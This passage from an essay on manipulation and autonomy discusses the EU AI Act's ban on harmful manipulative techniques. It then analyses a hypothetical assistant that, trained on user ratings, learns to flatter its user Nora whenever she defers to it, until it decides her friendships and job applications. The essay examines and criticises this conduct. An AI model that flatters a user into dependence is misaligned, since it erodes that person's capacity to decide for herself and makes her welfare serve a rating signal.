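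4. this causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The first three conditions make up a fairly demanding procedural test. Because the second covers effects as well as objectives, a regulator need not always prove that the company wanted to distort anyone's behaviour. The Act's preamble adds that a technique can count even when people are aware of it, provided they still can't control or resist it, so disclosure is not a complete defence.

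The fourth condition is about harm. The preamble mentions physical and psychological health and financial interests, which resemble the interests Lukes attributed to people regardless of their preferences. An AI system that secretly conditioned a pupil to hate tobacco might meet the first three conditions, but Article 5(1)(a) would not prohibit it unless it was likely to harm somebody. Other laws might still prohibit it.

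A legislature has good reasons to require harm, because a ban on all influence that impairs decisions could cover a great deal of ordinary advertising. But the requirement means that the drafters did not treat impaired decision-making as enough for a ban. Endorsement is not a defence, because a user who is delighted with a ruinous investment may still have suffered significant harm.

The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaches it can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but not this prohibition.

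### A user who endorses deferring to an assistant

Nora, an accountant, starts using an AI assistant to word difficult letters. Its developers train it on users' ratings, and it has come to praise her good sense whenever she leaves a decision to it. It never lies to her. Two years later it decides which friends she sees and which jobs she applies for. She wants to defer to it, wants to be moved by that desire, and has no reservations.

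A friend shows Nora how the developers trained the assistant. She replies that this only proves it has learned what suits her. She is healthy and has enough money. She has not made an important decision alone for over a year, and nobody knows whether she still could.

| Account | Verdict | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| **Lukes's real interests** | Unclear | What she would choose without the assistant's influence, or whether deferring is good for her |
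| **Frankfurt** | Her wish is her own | She is wholehearted about it |
| **Dworkin's early theory** | Unclear | Whether the praise subverted her reflection |
| **Dworkin's 1988 theory** | Unclear | Whether she can still reconsider and change |
| **Christman's later test** | Probably her own | She accepts its history, unless the praise has distorted her reflection |
| **Mele** | Unclear | Whether the praise bypassed her judgement and left her unable to stop |
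| **Stoljar** | Probably her own | She isn't acting on an oppressive norm |
| **Benson and Westlund** | Probably her own | She answers her friend's challenge herself |
| **Oshana** | Probably not autonomous | The company has great power over how she runs her life |
| **Enoch** | Unclear | Whether the company wronged her by shaping her wish in this way |
| **Kanwal and Tran's reflective endorsement** | Satisfied | Her final preferences approve of the history |
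| **Manipulation as hidden influence** | Manipulative at first, but perhaps not since her friend told her | Whether she knows how it influences her |
| **Manipulation as trickery** | Unclear | Whether she deserved the praise |
| **Graff** | The company may have acted wrongly | Whether the risk to users' autonomy was predictable and avoidable |
| **Article 5(1)(a)** | Probably not prohibited | No sign of significant harm |

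Most of the favourable verdicts on Nora's wish depend on what she thinks or says about it, and two years of praise may have produced those views. The verdicts could still be correct. Dworkin's novice chose obedience, and Nora may be bad at making decisions and glad to give them up.

She also has reasons to want help. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, argues that as life becomes more complicated, people without AI may be too overwhelmed to act effectively, while those who use it may end up living by somebody else's priorities. He recommends assistants that ask questions, as Socrates did, instead of steering people towards an answer. If Nora's assistant had asked what she hoped for from a new job before recommending one, she would at least have kept practising making decisions. Questions can steer people too, so this would reduce the assistant's influence without removing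 it.

The best available evidence about Nora would be what she can do without the assistant, which matters on both Dworkin's 1988 theory and Mele's. She could spend a few months making her own decisions, with ordinary advice from friends. If she managed and then chose to go back to the assistant, her choice would look like the novice's. If she became too anxious to choose a dentist, her earlier approval would look more like the willing addict's approval of his craving.

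Nora would have to agree to such a trial, since forcing her would override a decision that is hers to make. Somebody would also have to define what counts as managing, and a demanding standard would fail many people who have never used an assistant. But the trial is harder to game than a question about what she endorses, because a developer who trained an assistant so that its users passed would have to leave them able to manage without it.
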